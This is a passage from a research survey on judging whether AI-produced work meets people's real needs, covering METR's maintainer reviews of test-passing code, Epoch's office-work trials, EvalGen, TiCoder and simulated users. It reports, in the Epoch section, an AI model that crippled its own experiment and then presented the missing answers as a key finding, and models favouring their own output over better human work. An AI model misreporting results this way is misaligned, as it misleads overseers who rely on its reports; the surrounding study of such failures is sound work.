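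Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, while the dangers people fear from AI are physical. Proving that a new molecule is harmless would require a far more detailed model of the human body than any that exists, and accurate measurements of the bodies in question. Somebody would also have to keep inspecting physical equipment to make sure it still matched its model. He doubted that AI would remove these obstacles soon.

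The specification is a problem even if the model is perfect. "No harm to people" has no accepted mathematical definition, and a list of forbidden outcomes protects only against the ones somebody thought of.

The proposal addresses part of this. It doesn't require a model of everything, and it allows both the model and the specification to improve gradually. A world model can represent its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee accounts for what the model's builders don't know, and a specification can cover a few serious harms without trying to capture all human values. Nora Ammann, another co-author, made a similar case in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), accepting that the guarantees hold only relative to a model. Engineers already rely on models with safety margins for bridges and aircraft, so an imperfect model may be much better than none.

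The replies are convincing for narrow systems, such as a power grid controller, where engineers have good models and know which failures they want to prevent. They are much less convincing for a general-purpose AI agent that talks to people, because the world model would have to predict how people respond. The 737 MAX's designers incorrectly predicted how pilots would respond, though they had only one fault to consider.

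The events of 2026 strengthen the case for the proposal's verifier but not for its world model. When the proposal appeared, critics could reasonably say that proofs about real software cost too much. With Claude's 180 million lines, that objection has largely been met for the verifier. Dickson's objection still stands, because more proofs do not make the world model any more accurate. A proof that the A320's thrust reversers would open on landing would have been valid under a world model that wrongly assumed both wheels touch down together.

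In this section's cases, mathematicians decided what was needed by posing the problems, and the people who wrote fuzz tests and technical standards decided what the software needed to do. Lean experts, increasingly helped by AI agents, compared the formal statements with what people meant. Engineers at Anthropic, Theorem and Google DeepMind chose the models of processors and operating systems, and Claude's fuzzing exposed one false assumption about Lean's runtime. Mathematicians reading the papers and programmers running the patched libraries have only begun to judge the results in use. Mathematicians still decide whether to accept the theorems, and each library's maintainers decide whether to accept the patches.

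## Code that passes its tests but that maintainers would not accept

Most software has no formal statement for a proof checker to work from. Programmers rely instead on automated tests, short programs that run part of the code and compare the result with the expected one. A set of tests is a partial specification, so passing it is a form of verification. In an open-source project, anyone can read the code and propose a change, called a pull request. The maintainers, who are responsible for the project, decide whether to accept it, which is called merging.

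AI agents often write code that passes the tests but that maintainers would refuse to merge. METR, a research organization that measures what AI models can do, has studied this twice.

### Eighteen issues scored by tests and by hand

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial in which experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. This was surprising because the same models did well on coding benchmarks. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested one possible explanation, that automatic scoring makes the models look more useful than they are.

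METR took 18 issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) from the trial. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a large JavaScript library, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. Each issue had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average. METR gave the issues to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without showing it the tests that the original programmer had written for each one. METR's staff then read one attempt at each of 15 of the 18 issues and judged whether the project could merge it without substantial extra work. They excluded runs in which the agent had found the original solution on GitHub, where the code is hosted.

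The agent passed all the tests in 38 percent of its attempts (±19 points). The staff read 15 of the attempts, including four that had passed the tests, and found none of the 15 fit to merge.

| Fault | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Major parts of the change lack adequate tests | 10 | 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of the 9 that needed it | 3 |
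| Formatting, linting or typing faults | 8 | 3 |
| Other poor code, such as verbose or brittle code | 7 | 2 |

A linter is a program that checks code against a project's style rules. Every attempt had at least three of the five kinds of fault. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair an attempt that passed the tests, about a third of the time the original work took.

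These numbers are small, and both projects have unusually high standards. The reviewers were METR staff, so nobody with authority over stdlib-js or hypothesis gave an opinion.

### Blind review by maintainers

METR's second study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from 12 open-source projects. Four maintainers of three of those projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes. The changes came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main analysis counted only changes that had passed the benchmark's tests.

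The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, as they would any others. They knew that people had written some of the changes but not which ones, although they could sometimes have guessed. For each change, they accepted it or asked for revisions, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being ready to merge.

METR had included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged in the past. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these. METR treated that as the most any author could expect from such reviewers, and divided the AI models' acceptance rates by it:

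adjusted rate = acceptance rate / 0.68

So if the maintainers accepted 34 percent of a model's changes, its adjusted rate was 50 percent.

Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The models' benchmark scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates, and 35 points higher than their unadjusted rates. METR also estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each model could complete half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. These estimates extrapolate beyond most of the data, so the large gap is more reliable than either figure.

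Maintainers refused some changes for failures of verification, because the change did not fix the issue or broke other code and the tests had missed this. They refused others for poor code quality. Claude Opus 4's changes were hardly more likely to be accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of them failed only on quality where the older model's had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality.

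METR helped the models by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, but put them at a disadvantage by allowing each only one attempt. A human developer normally gets comments and revises, and the 47 human-written changes were the versions that the projects had finally merged. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it expects better prompting to solve many of the problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also more than a year old, so the size of the gap may well be out of date, but the tests still cover only part of what maintainers want, which is the reason for the gap.

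Code that needs repairs can still save time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) found signs that newer models speed developers up. The effect was probably larger than the data showed, because some developers stayed out of the study, or left tasks out of it, when they expected AI to help a lot.

### Maintainers who refuse their own projects' code

The 68 percent compares one maintainer's verdict on a change with the project's earlier decision to merge it. It does not measure how often two maintainers disagree, and the two from scikit-learn reviewed different changes. Maintainers turned down about a third of the changes that their own projects had merged, but this may partly reflect standards that have changed since, or the absence of the automatic checks that maintainers usually have. It therefore does not show that their judgment is too inconsistent to use as a standard.

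On average, the maintainers rated the human-written changes 90 percent of the way to being ready to merge, and they rated about 85 percent of these changes at least 80 percent of the way there. So their objections to them seem to have been mostly about finishing touches. METR repeated the analysis with a lower bar, counting a change as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80 percent of the way there. The models' scores were still only about half of their benchmark scores, so fussiness about details can't explain most of the gap.

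Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, which examines faults in coding benchmarks, notes that programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so a different but equally good solution may fail them. This seems to be uncommon in SWE-bench Verified, whose makers had people screen out such tests. When METR's maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 issues, they found only one where a valid fix had failed the tests.

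### Rules that somebody could write down

Many of the faults that METR found in 2025 were violations of rules that software could enforce. A linter catches bad formatting, and other tools measure how much of the code the tests run. METR had told the agent to run any linting steps, yet 11 of the 15 attempts had formatting, linting or typing faults. An agent may ignore a written rule, but maintainers can set up tools to automatically block any change that breaks it.

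Three of the issues METR describes in detail show how far such rules can go.

The first asked for a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji in half. The agent's function worked, but it was longer than the human version, checked its inputs unnecessarily, and did its own counting although the library already had a function for that. A linter would miss most of this, but "use the library's existing functions" is an easy rule to write, and a language model that can search the library could plausibly enforce it.

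The second concerned hypothesis, which generates test data for a given type. Users can register their own generator for a type, and theirs should take priority. The agent added support for type aliases (alternative names for types) but ignored any generator that a user had registered for an alias. The issue did not mention this case, although a comment under it suggested handling aliases much like an older feature. The original programmer had written tests for the case, and the agent's code failed two of them. A machine could check this requirement because somebody who knew what users needed had already written it into tests.

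The third issue was a request for a function that applies another function to every item in a list. The agent's version returned the list afterwards, while the human's returned nothing. The agent's version also skipped gaps in the list, unlike the human's. METR's reviewer believed that skipping gaps was JavaScript's usual behavior. The issue didn't specify what the function should do in either case, and the tests didn't check. The reviewer could not tell which behavior was right and recorded no fault in the core function.

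Both versions are reasonable, but somebody has to choose, because other people's programs will come to depend on the choice. An AI reviewer could point out the two differences and look up what similar functions in the library do. If those functions all do the same thing, that probably settles it, but otherwise the maintainers have to decide what kind of library they want.

Choices like this are rare in METR's results, partly because of how METR picked the issues. People had already solved all of them, and in the 2026 study the projects had merged the solutions. In ordinary work, maintainers also decide whether to have a feature at all, knowing they may have to maintain it for years. Neither study included that decision, so neither shows how well AI would make it.

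### Freelance projects and office work

A lot of paid work has no tests. The Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, measures how often AI agents can do real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. It has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

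Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with one that a paid professional produced for the same project. The index's main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects where they judge the AI's work at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the standard as quality that a paying client would accept.

The index uses people because some qualities of the work are hard for software to check. Suppose a client orders an animated video with a supplied voiceover, a flat visual style and no subtitles. Software could confirm that the voiceover is there and the subtitles are not, but it would have much more trouble deciding whether the animation suits the words. No client would think to list everything that could make the video look amateurish, and evaluators who compare it with a professional's don't need such a list. But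 the evaluators are only standing in for the client, who might have cared about something else.

The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index was launched in October 2025 and 16.1 percent eight months later. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. AI has therefore become better at providing what clients want, even though what they want is hard to write down.

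The research group Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own work, with the actual customer as the grader. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in October. Six models each attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning research. They had one attempt at each task, no help, and roughly the information a new employee would get. Epoch scored the results against a rubric of what it would expect from an employee's work.

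In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the rubric on average. The paper still considers this a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of the tested models' output so tightly that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. Its code may have run perfectly, but its report would have misled a reader who trusted it.

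Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Hong and colleagues dropped that task from the evaluation, and Epoch now partly automates it. Epoch's staff could automate the task because they had seen enough of the charts to know when a chart was good enough.

Newer models took part in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. An organization choosing between them on benchmarks alone would have missed this difference. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for letting an agent decide when its own work is finished.

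### AI reviewers as predictors of acceptance

A separate AI reviewer might do better, and it would be much cheaper than a maintainer's time. METR raised the possibility in 2025, when it asked how well language models could judge the qualities that tests don't measure. *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, an unsigned web page, reports that AI graders agreed with human experts 66 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71 percent of the time. Those figures are for complex professional work in general, not for code review.

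The AI graders look almost as good as the experts, but the five-point gap probably understates the difference. Suppose that every piece of work is either good or bad, that each expert is right with probability *q*, and that graders make their mistakes independently. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71, which gives q ≈ 0.82

An AI grader that is right with probability *r* agrees with an expert when both are right or both are wrong, so

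qr + (1 − q)(1 − r) = 0.66, which gives r ≈ 0.75

Under these simplified assumptions, the experts are right 82 percent of the time and the AI is right 75 percent of the time. If the AI tends to make the same mistakes as the experts, its real accuracy is below 75 percent.

The same page reports that a grader based on OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed less with the experts when it judged the output of OpenAI's stronger models. Together with Epoch's finding, this is a reason to have one developer's model write the code and another developer's model review it.

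METR's 296 changes would make a good test of AI reviewers. The most useful way to score it would be to count separately the changes that the AI reviewer accepts but the maintainers refused, and the good changes that it refuses. The rate of agreement would be a poor score because a reviewer could do fairly well without reading any code. Before METR's adjustment, the maintainers accepted only a third to a half as many AI-written changes as passed the tests, so a reviewer that refused every one would have agreed with them at least half the time. On the 47 human-written changes, a reviewer that accepted everything would have agreed 68 percent of the time.

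Wrongly sending a change back to an AI agent is also much less serious than wrongly merging one, since it wastes only a little computing time, while a bad merge may affect the project's users. So a project could reasonably let an AI reviewer send changes back long before it trusted one to merge them. METR expects that maintainers' standards may shift as agents write and review more code, so the project would have to keep comparing the reviewer's decisions with theirs. Such a shift would be a form of criteria drift, in which people change their grading criteria as they look at what they are grading.

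In these cases, people had worked out what they needed before the AI started. Users and maintainers had done so through the issues, freelancers' clients through their briefs, and Epoch's staff through their own work. Programmers wrote tests for some of those needs, and METR's staff and the maintainers checked the rest by reading the AI's code. Few people checked assumptions about the environment, although Epoch's graders caught GPT-6 Astra's mistaken assumption about how much output its experiment needed. METR's reviews were hypothetical and no project merged the AI-written code, so nobody judged it in use, and the only real acceptance was at Epoch, whose staff decided that AI could make their basic charts.

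## AI that helps people work out their own criteria

METR's maintainers and Epoch's staff could grade an AI's work because they already knew what they wanted. Many people who commission a system can't yet say what would make its output good. Several research tools use AI to help them find out, by proposing criteria, showing examples or asking questions, and then turn the answers into checks that software can run.

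### How EvalGen picks its checks

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, describe EvalGen, a prototype for developers who give a language model the same task many times, such as extracting symptoms from medical notes. These developers soon have more outputs than they can read. They could use an AI judge, but it is prone to the same mistakes as the model it grades, so somebody has to check the judge too. EvalGen splits that work between AI and the developer:

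1. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, reads the developer's instructions for the task and proposes criteria, such as a ban on links. The developer edits the list, deletes some criteria and adds others.
2. For each criterion, GPT-4 writes several candidate checks. Some are short programs and others are instructions for an AI judge, and each check either passes or fails an output.
3. While EvalGen runs the candidates, the developer marks outputs good or bad for as long as they like.
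4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that agrees best with the developer's marks.

EvalGen measures agreement with two rates. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that the checks catch. The false failure rate is the share of good outputs that they wrongly reject. A set of checks rejects an output if any one of them fails it. The paper combines the two rates into a score called alignment:

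alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − false failure rate) / (coverage + (1 − false failure rate))

This is the harmonic mean of coverage and the share of good outputs that pass, so it is low if either is low.

Suppose a developer marks ten product descriptions, four bad and six good, and the checks reject three of the bad ones and one of the good ones. Coverage is 3/4 = 0.75, the false failure rate is 1/6 ≈ 0.17, and alignment is about 0.79. If the developer then adds a check that rejects the fourth bad description but also two more good ones, coverage rises to 4/4 = 1, the false failure rate rises to 3/6 = 0.5, and alignment falls to about 0.67.

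The lower-scoring set could still be the better one, because the formula leaves out how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a bad output reveals a patient's name, for example, a clinic might be willing to redo half of its good summaries to catch every leak. EvalGen lets the developer limit the false failure rate, but only someone who knows what the outputs are for can choose that limit sensibly.

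Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that chooses criteria without asking anyone. They used two tasks: extracting facts from 84 doctor-patient conversations and writing descriptions of 100 Amazon products.

| | Medical: EvalGen | Medical: SPADE | Products: EvalGen | Products: SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 27 of 84 | 27 of 84 | 49 of 100 | 49 of 100 |
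| Checks kept | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage | 33% | 33% | 73% | 49% |
| False failure rate | 10% | 10% | 39% | 39% |
| Alignment | 48% | 48% | 66% | 54% |

EvalGen did better on the product descriptions and equally well on the medical notes with fewer checks, although it used only 16 marked outputs per task and SPADE used all of them. One of SPADE's medical checks was for a neutral tone, which the task did not need. But the researchers chose EvalGen's criteria and marked the outputs themselves, which probably helped it. Neither tool was good enough to rely on, since both missed two-thirds of the bad medical outputs and rejected about 20 of the 51 good product descriptions. Current models would presumably write better checks, but they would still need to find out whether users care about criteria such as tone.

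### Nine practitioners and a hundred tweets

The researchers then watched nine people who build products with language models use EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. The supplied task was to pick out up to three well-known people or things, but no hashtags, from each of 100 tweets.

Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by the criteria that GPT-4 suggested, and one said the suggestions cured their writer's block. The participants were less happy with the finished checks. On a seven-point scale, they rated the checks' agreement with their own marks from 1 to 6, with an average of 3.8.

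One reason was that many participants changed their minds while marking. Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had:

- Two participants began by rejecting any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns.
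- Another noticed that the model sometimes copied a hashtag and sometimes dropped the # and kept the word, and was no longer sure what the rule against hashtags should forbid. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said.
- One of the two who had changed the proper-noun rule twice marked an output bad only to be consistent with earlier marks. EvalGen then chose its checks partly on the basis of marks that the participant did not believe in.

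Two participants marked some outputs before choosing criteria, and both found it useful. According to the preprint by Shankar and colleagues, one said that marking had revealed rules missing from the task instructions. Another participant, who had started with the criteria, thought EvalGen should force everyone to look at 20 examples first.

### How far the evidence for drift goes

The paper concludes that it is "impossible to completely determine evaluation criteria prior to human judging" of a model's outputs, but nine people and one session are weak evidence for such a broad claim. The participants had no stake in the tweets and had never done the task. Someone who had run a tweet-tagging service for a year might have arrived with settled criteria. Some criteria, such as a word limit, are also easy to set in advance.

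Shankar and colleagues anticipate the objection that criteria would settle with more time. They reply that the participants were adapting their criteria to one model's behavior, so a new model could unsettle those criteria again. They compare this with courts, which keep refining their standards as new cases arrive. Teachers also often revise a marking scheme once they see which mistakes students make.

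Other studies give this some support. In *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues interviewed eight practitioners who used a different tool, and one struggled because he had to define his criteria before he could see any output. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) is better evidence that drift can last beyond a single session. Scientists rated research ideas in two waves, with some control ideas in both, and their standards shifted between the waves. A system tuned to the first wave's standards may therefore appear to improve without producing ideas that the scientists would later rate more highly.

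However, a change of criteria is not always an improvement. The two participants who relaxed "all proper nouns" to "most" may have realized that a stray common noun does no harm. Or they may have got used to a model that kept making the same mistake, as Boehm's users got used to the faults of their systems. We can't tell which from the study, but in the second case the original criterion was better, and a tool that follows its user's latest marks would help the user accept a worse system.

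The hashtag case suggests that drift shows only that criteria need examples, not that people are needed. A language model could have read the 100 outputs and flagged the two ways of handling hashtags so that a person could decide which was right. The study didn't test this, so it can't show that a person had to read the outputs.

Two other participants are better evidence that people are needed. Both wanted to keep hashtags out of the results. One meant that a tweet containing #Nike should not produce "Nike" at all, while the other wanted "Nike" without the # sign. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the # character and so suited only the second. GPT-4 could not have worked out from more examples which of them was right, because they wanted different things. It could have made a good guess from a description of what each planned to do with the list, but they would have had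 to supply that too.

Newer tools build on the finding that people discover their criteria by looking at outputs. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, which starts from scored examples and looks for qualities that are common to outputs with the same score and distinguish them from the rest. The person no longer has to state the criteria first, but somebody still has to supply or correct the scores.

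### When a new wording changes the judge

If people's criteria keep changing, they have to keep rewriting the rubric, the written criteria that an AI judge follows. But *When Rubrics Backfire* reports that sensible-looking edits, including ones that were supposed to leave the criteria unchanged, can shift a judge's preferences in a consistent direction. The edited rubrics passed the usual validation and the judges did as well as before on benchmarks, but their accuracy fell by up to 27.9 percent on the kind of material they were meant to judge.

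That figure is the worst case, and many edits may do little damage. The greater worry is that the usual check missed the damage. A team that tests a new rubric on a general benchmark would see no change and start using the rubric. If the team then trains another model on the judge's verdicts, that model learns the shifted preferences and keeps them after somebody corrects the rubric.

A judge's verdicts can also stay the same when an edit to the rubric should change them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 health conversations and used a language model to reverse the meaning of each criterion, leaving the conversation and the answer unchanged. A judge that followed the rubric should have reversed every verdict. Gemma and LLaMA, two families of open-weight models, did so in 16.8 percent and 32.2 percent of cases. The model that wrote the reversed criteria, Mistral-7B, is small and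 may have gotten some of them wrong, and stronger judges probably follow a rubric more closely. Even so, people who edit a rubric can't assume that the judge's verdicts will change in the way they intended, or only in that way.

The practical remedy is to keep a set of outputs from the real task, marked by the people whose criteria the judge is meant to apply, and to run the judge on that set after every edit. When their criteria drift, those people also have to review their old marks. Participants in the EvalGen study could revise their marks, but one asked whether maintaining the checks would mean repeating the entire process.

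### Settling a programmer's meaning case by case

Concrete cases depend less on wording than rubrics do. Shuvendu Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, gives the example of a programmer who asks an AI to remove duplicates from a list. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one programmer might want 1, 2, 3, 4, while another might want 1, 3, 4, with both 2s removed. A language model will typically write code that produces the first result. Asking the programmer which result they want for this list would settle the matter.

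In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses the term for automatically translating what a user informally wants into specifications that software can check. These specifications range from single tests, to conditions that every output must meet, to complete descriptions from which software can generate the program. This translation differs from checking a mathematical statement against a finished text, because a programmer's request usually leaves a lot out.

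Lahiri and his colleagues have been developing a tool for this, called TiCoder, since 2022. A language model writes a number of candidate programs and tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every program. It then picks the test that divides the programs most evenly, using the score

score = programs in the smaller group / programs in the larger group

TiCoder scores each test by how evenly it splits the candidate programs. A test that five of ten programs pass scores 1, while one that nine pass scores 1/9. TiCoder shows the user the highest-scoring test, asks whether it is right, and discards the programs that are inconsistent with the answer. When the split is even, either answer removes about half of the programs. The first TiCoder paper, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), reports that the tool took an average of 1.7 questions on one benchmark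 and 1.5 on another to reach a test that matched the user's intention.

In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tried it on 15 programmers, nine of them from academia. Each programmer did three short tasks, using a different assistant for each, and had to say which of the AI's programs, if any, was correct.

| What the assistant did | Correct answers | Average time | Mental load (0–100) |
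|---|---|---|---|
| Showed five programs | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| First asked whether two tests were right | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| First asked for the right output in two tests | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

Only the rise to 84 percent was statistically significant. The differences in time could be due to chance, but participants reported significantly less mental load with both versions of TiCoder.

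The study provides less evidence about how to find out what people want, because the researchers decided what the program should do. They gave participants a description of it and answered their questions, so the study measured whether people could recognize a program that matched the description.

Even then, the participants made mistakes. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0. Everyone who saw the test with the answer 0 approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that some people might also have approved 3 if the AI had suggested it. TiCoder would then have discarded every correct program. On another task, though, every participant who saw TiCoder's wrong answers rejected them.

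Fakhoury and colleagues also ran TiCoder on 591 benchmark problems with a simulated user who always answered correctly. On one benchmark, GPT-4's first answer was right 67 percent of the time. One yes-or-no question raised this to 82 percent, and five raised it to 84 percent. The paper's abstract gives an average gain of 46 percentage points across all models when the user also corrects wrong outputs, but the average calculated from the results table is about 33.5 points. These figures are now out of date. The weaker models gained most because many of their candidate programs were faulty, and current models write far fewer faulty programs. But even a better model can't infer which list a programmer wants from "remove duplicates" without a clue from the programmer or the surrounding code.

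### From a few cases to a full specification

Once someone has decided the correct output for a few cases, software can use those cases to grade a more general specification. Lahiri describes two properties to look for. A specification is sound if it accepts the correct output in every test, and complete to the extent that it rejects wrong outputs made by altering correct ones. These properties are closely related to EvalGen's two rates, with soundness corresponding to a false failure rate of zero and completeness to coverage.

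Take a program that should list the elements two lists have in common. GPT-4 wrote a specification with two conditions, that every element of the result is in both lists and that the result has no repeats. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct result is 2, 3. As an illustration, consider four wrong results:

| Wrong result | GPT-4's specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
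| 2, 3, 4 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2, 2, 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2 | Accepts | Rejects |
| An empty list | Accepts | Rejects |

GPT-4's specification is sound here but only 50 percent complete. A program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. The corrected version also requires the result to include every shared element. Expert reviewers had rated the original "strong", and an automated check exposed the gap they missed. So software can outperform careful people at comparing a specification with known cases, which is one part of validation.

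But the software needs the cases first, and Lahiri writes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". (An oracle is a source of right answers.) The user has to decide, for instance, whether a number that occurs twice in both lists should appear once or twice in the result. Lahiri lists as an open problem how to choose which questions are worth a user's time. Also, most of the evidence comes from small, self-contained functions, while programmers mostly change existing systems.

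Newer work suggests that asking more questions does not always produce better specifications. In *Eliciting Specifications* (Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent asked a simulated developer up to three or up to ten questions before a model wrote a specification in Lean. Across 189 tasks, the questions seemed to help when Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked them and GPT-5.6 or Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the specification. When Sonnet did both, the questions seemed to make the results worse at either limit.

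AI can also infer the wrong intention from code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gives models faulty programs and classifies the specifications they write. A "misled" specification describes what the faulty program does, and a "weak" one is too loose to expose the fault. Both let the program pass verification. The paper proposes having the model work out what the program should do from the requirement alone before it looks at the code. EvalGen's participants might have benefited from the same precaution. If they had written down what they needed before seeing the outputs, they could later have checked whether they changed their criteria because they understood their needs better or because they were settling for what the model produced.

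Examples can also help people who don't read formal specifications. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) tests whether language models can write test cases for specifications in Alloy, a language for describing how the parts of a system relate. A hospital manager who can't read Alloy could still look at an example in which two patients share a bed and say whether that should be allowed.

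### Questions that people can't answer yet

A programmer can usually say whether a test is right, but a shopper asked about the lug depth (tread depth) of a hiking boot may have no answer until somebody explains why it matters. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) applies a distinction from economics to this problem. People can state some preferences when asked, such as their size. They recognize others only when they see examples, and they need an explanation to work out the rest.

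Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. For each feature, participants could answer directly or ask for examples or an explanation. None answered all ten directly. Participants stated a preference 85 percent of the time after seeing examples and 75 percent of the time after an explanation. The features that people needed help with also varied from person to person, so an AI agent can't use one fixed script.

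This supports the view that people often need examples to work out their criteria, and AI can supply those. But the study counted any written answer as a preference, and did not test whether people stuck to their answers or were happier with the sweater they would have bought.

In a benchmark with simulated shoppers, models were much worse at helping shoppers work out their preferences than at searching for an item. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3 percent of the time when it had the full list of preferences. When it had five turns of conversation to help the shopper work them out, the shopper ended up with the right item only 27.6 percent of the time. None of the five models exceeded 56 percent on this second task in any of the three product areas. GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine clarifying questions, which works well only with people who already know the answers. Newer models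 may do better, since showing more examples and explaining more is a fairly simple remedy.

The benchmark makes the task easier than real shopping by giving each simulated shopper a target item from the start, so the conversation only has to uncover its features. A real shopper may have no target, and the examples an agent chooses could then help shape what the shopper wants. An agent that showed only expensive boots might leave its user sincerely wanting expensive boots. That would be a serious fault in a tool meant to find out what people need, and asking the user afterwards would not reveal it.

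AI interviewers give people more room to explain themselves than a list of questions does. An early study, *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), found that models questioning people freely sometimes learned their preferences more accurately and with less effort than methods based on labels or written prompts. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), people talked to an AI interviewer by text or voice and then filled in a standard survey. A large majority said the interview captured their views much better than the survey. Those who chose to speak strongly preferred the interview, while support for the survey was highest among those who typed. *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026) used AI interviews to learn people's taste in images, and participants said they understood their own taste better afterwards.

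People can feel understood by an interviewer that would still predict their decisions badly. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) argues that interviews bring out people's traits but not the rules they decide by. It also notes that several earlier studies of AI interviews never compared them with a fixed set of questions. An interviewer might learn that a developer is careful and hates clutter, but it would have to show them a tweet that mentions Nike's shoes to learn whether they accept "Nike Shoes" as an answer. One EvalGen participant was happy with that answer and another wanted just "Nike".

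In this section's studies, people and AI worked out together what was needed. AI proposed criteria, examples and questions, and people chose among them. Software did much of the comparison between specifications and needs, using cases whose correct results came from people or reference solutions. Nobody checked the assumptions about the environment, such as whether 100 tweets were typical of what a finished product would receive. The studies ended before anyone deployed the systems, so nobody judged them in use. EvalGen's participants and TiCoder's programmers accepted individual checks, tests and programs, but none had to accept a system that other people would depend on.

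## Simulated people as stand-ins for real users

EvalGen and TiCoder still need a person to say which output is right. One alternative is to ask a language model that imitates the person. If the imitation were good enough, a team could learn overnight what thousands of users think of a design. Several large studies have compared such imitations with the people they imitate.

### Building a stand-in

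A researcher builds a stand-in by putting information about a person into a language model's instructions and asking the model to answer as that person would. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) distinguishes invented people who represent a general population from stand-ins for particular individuals, often called digital twins.

The simplest way to simulate a person is to give a model a few demographic facts, such as age, sex, race and political party. Researchers can add a paragraph that the person wrote about themselves, their answers to past surveys, or the transcript of a long interview. They can also train the model further on how other people answered the same questions, but this requires asking many real people first.

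### A thousand interviewed Americans

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried these recipes on the same 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their lives and their views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (a long-running questionnaire on American attitudes), took a personality test, and played games in which they decided how to share real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

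The researchers then had a language model answer the survey as each participant, without showing it that person's answers to the questions being scored. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5.

People don't always give the same answer twice, so the repeat session shows how much accuracy is reasonable to expect. The last column divides each score by the participants' own consistency.

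| Information used | Survey answers matched | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None (always the sample's most common answer) | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| A self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 75% |
| Past survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

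Other papers often quote an earlier result for the interview-based simulations, 85 percent of people's own consistency. That sounds close to perfect, but the first row shows that one can reach 75 percent without knowing anything about the individual. Measured from there, the interview covers half of the distance to people's own consistency:

(69.4 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 0.50

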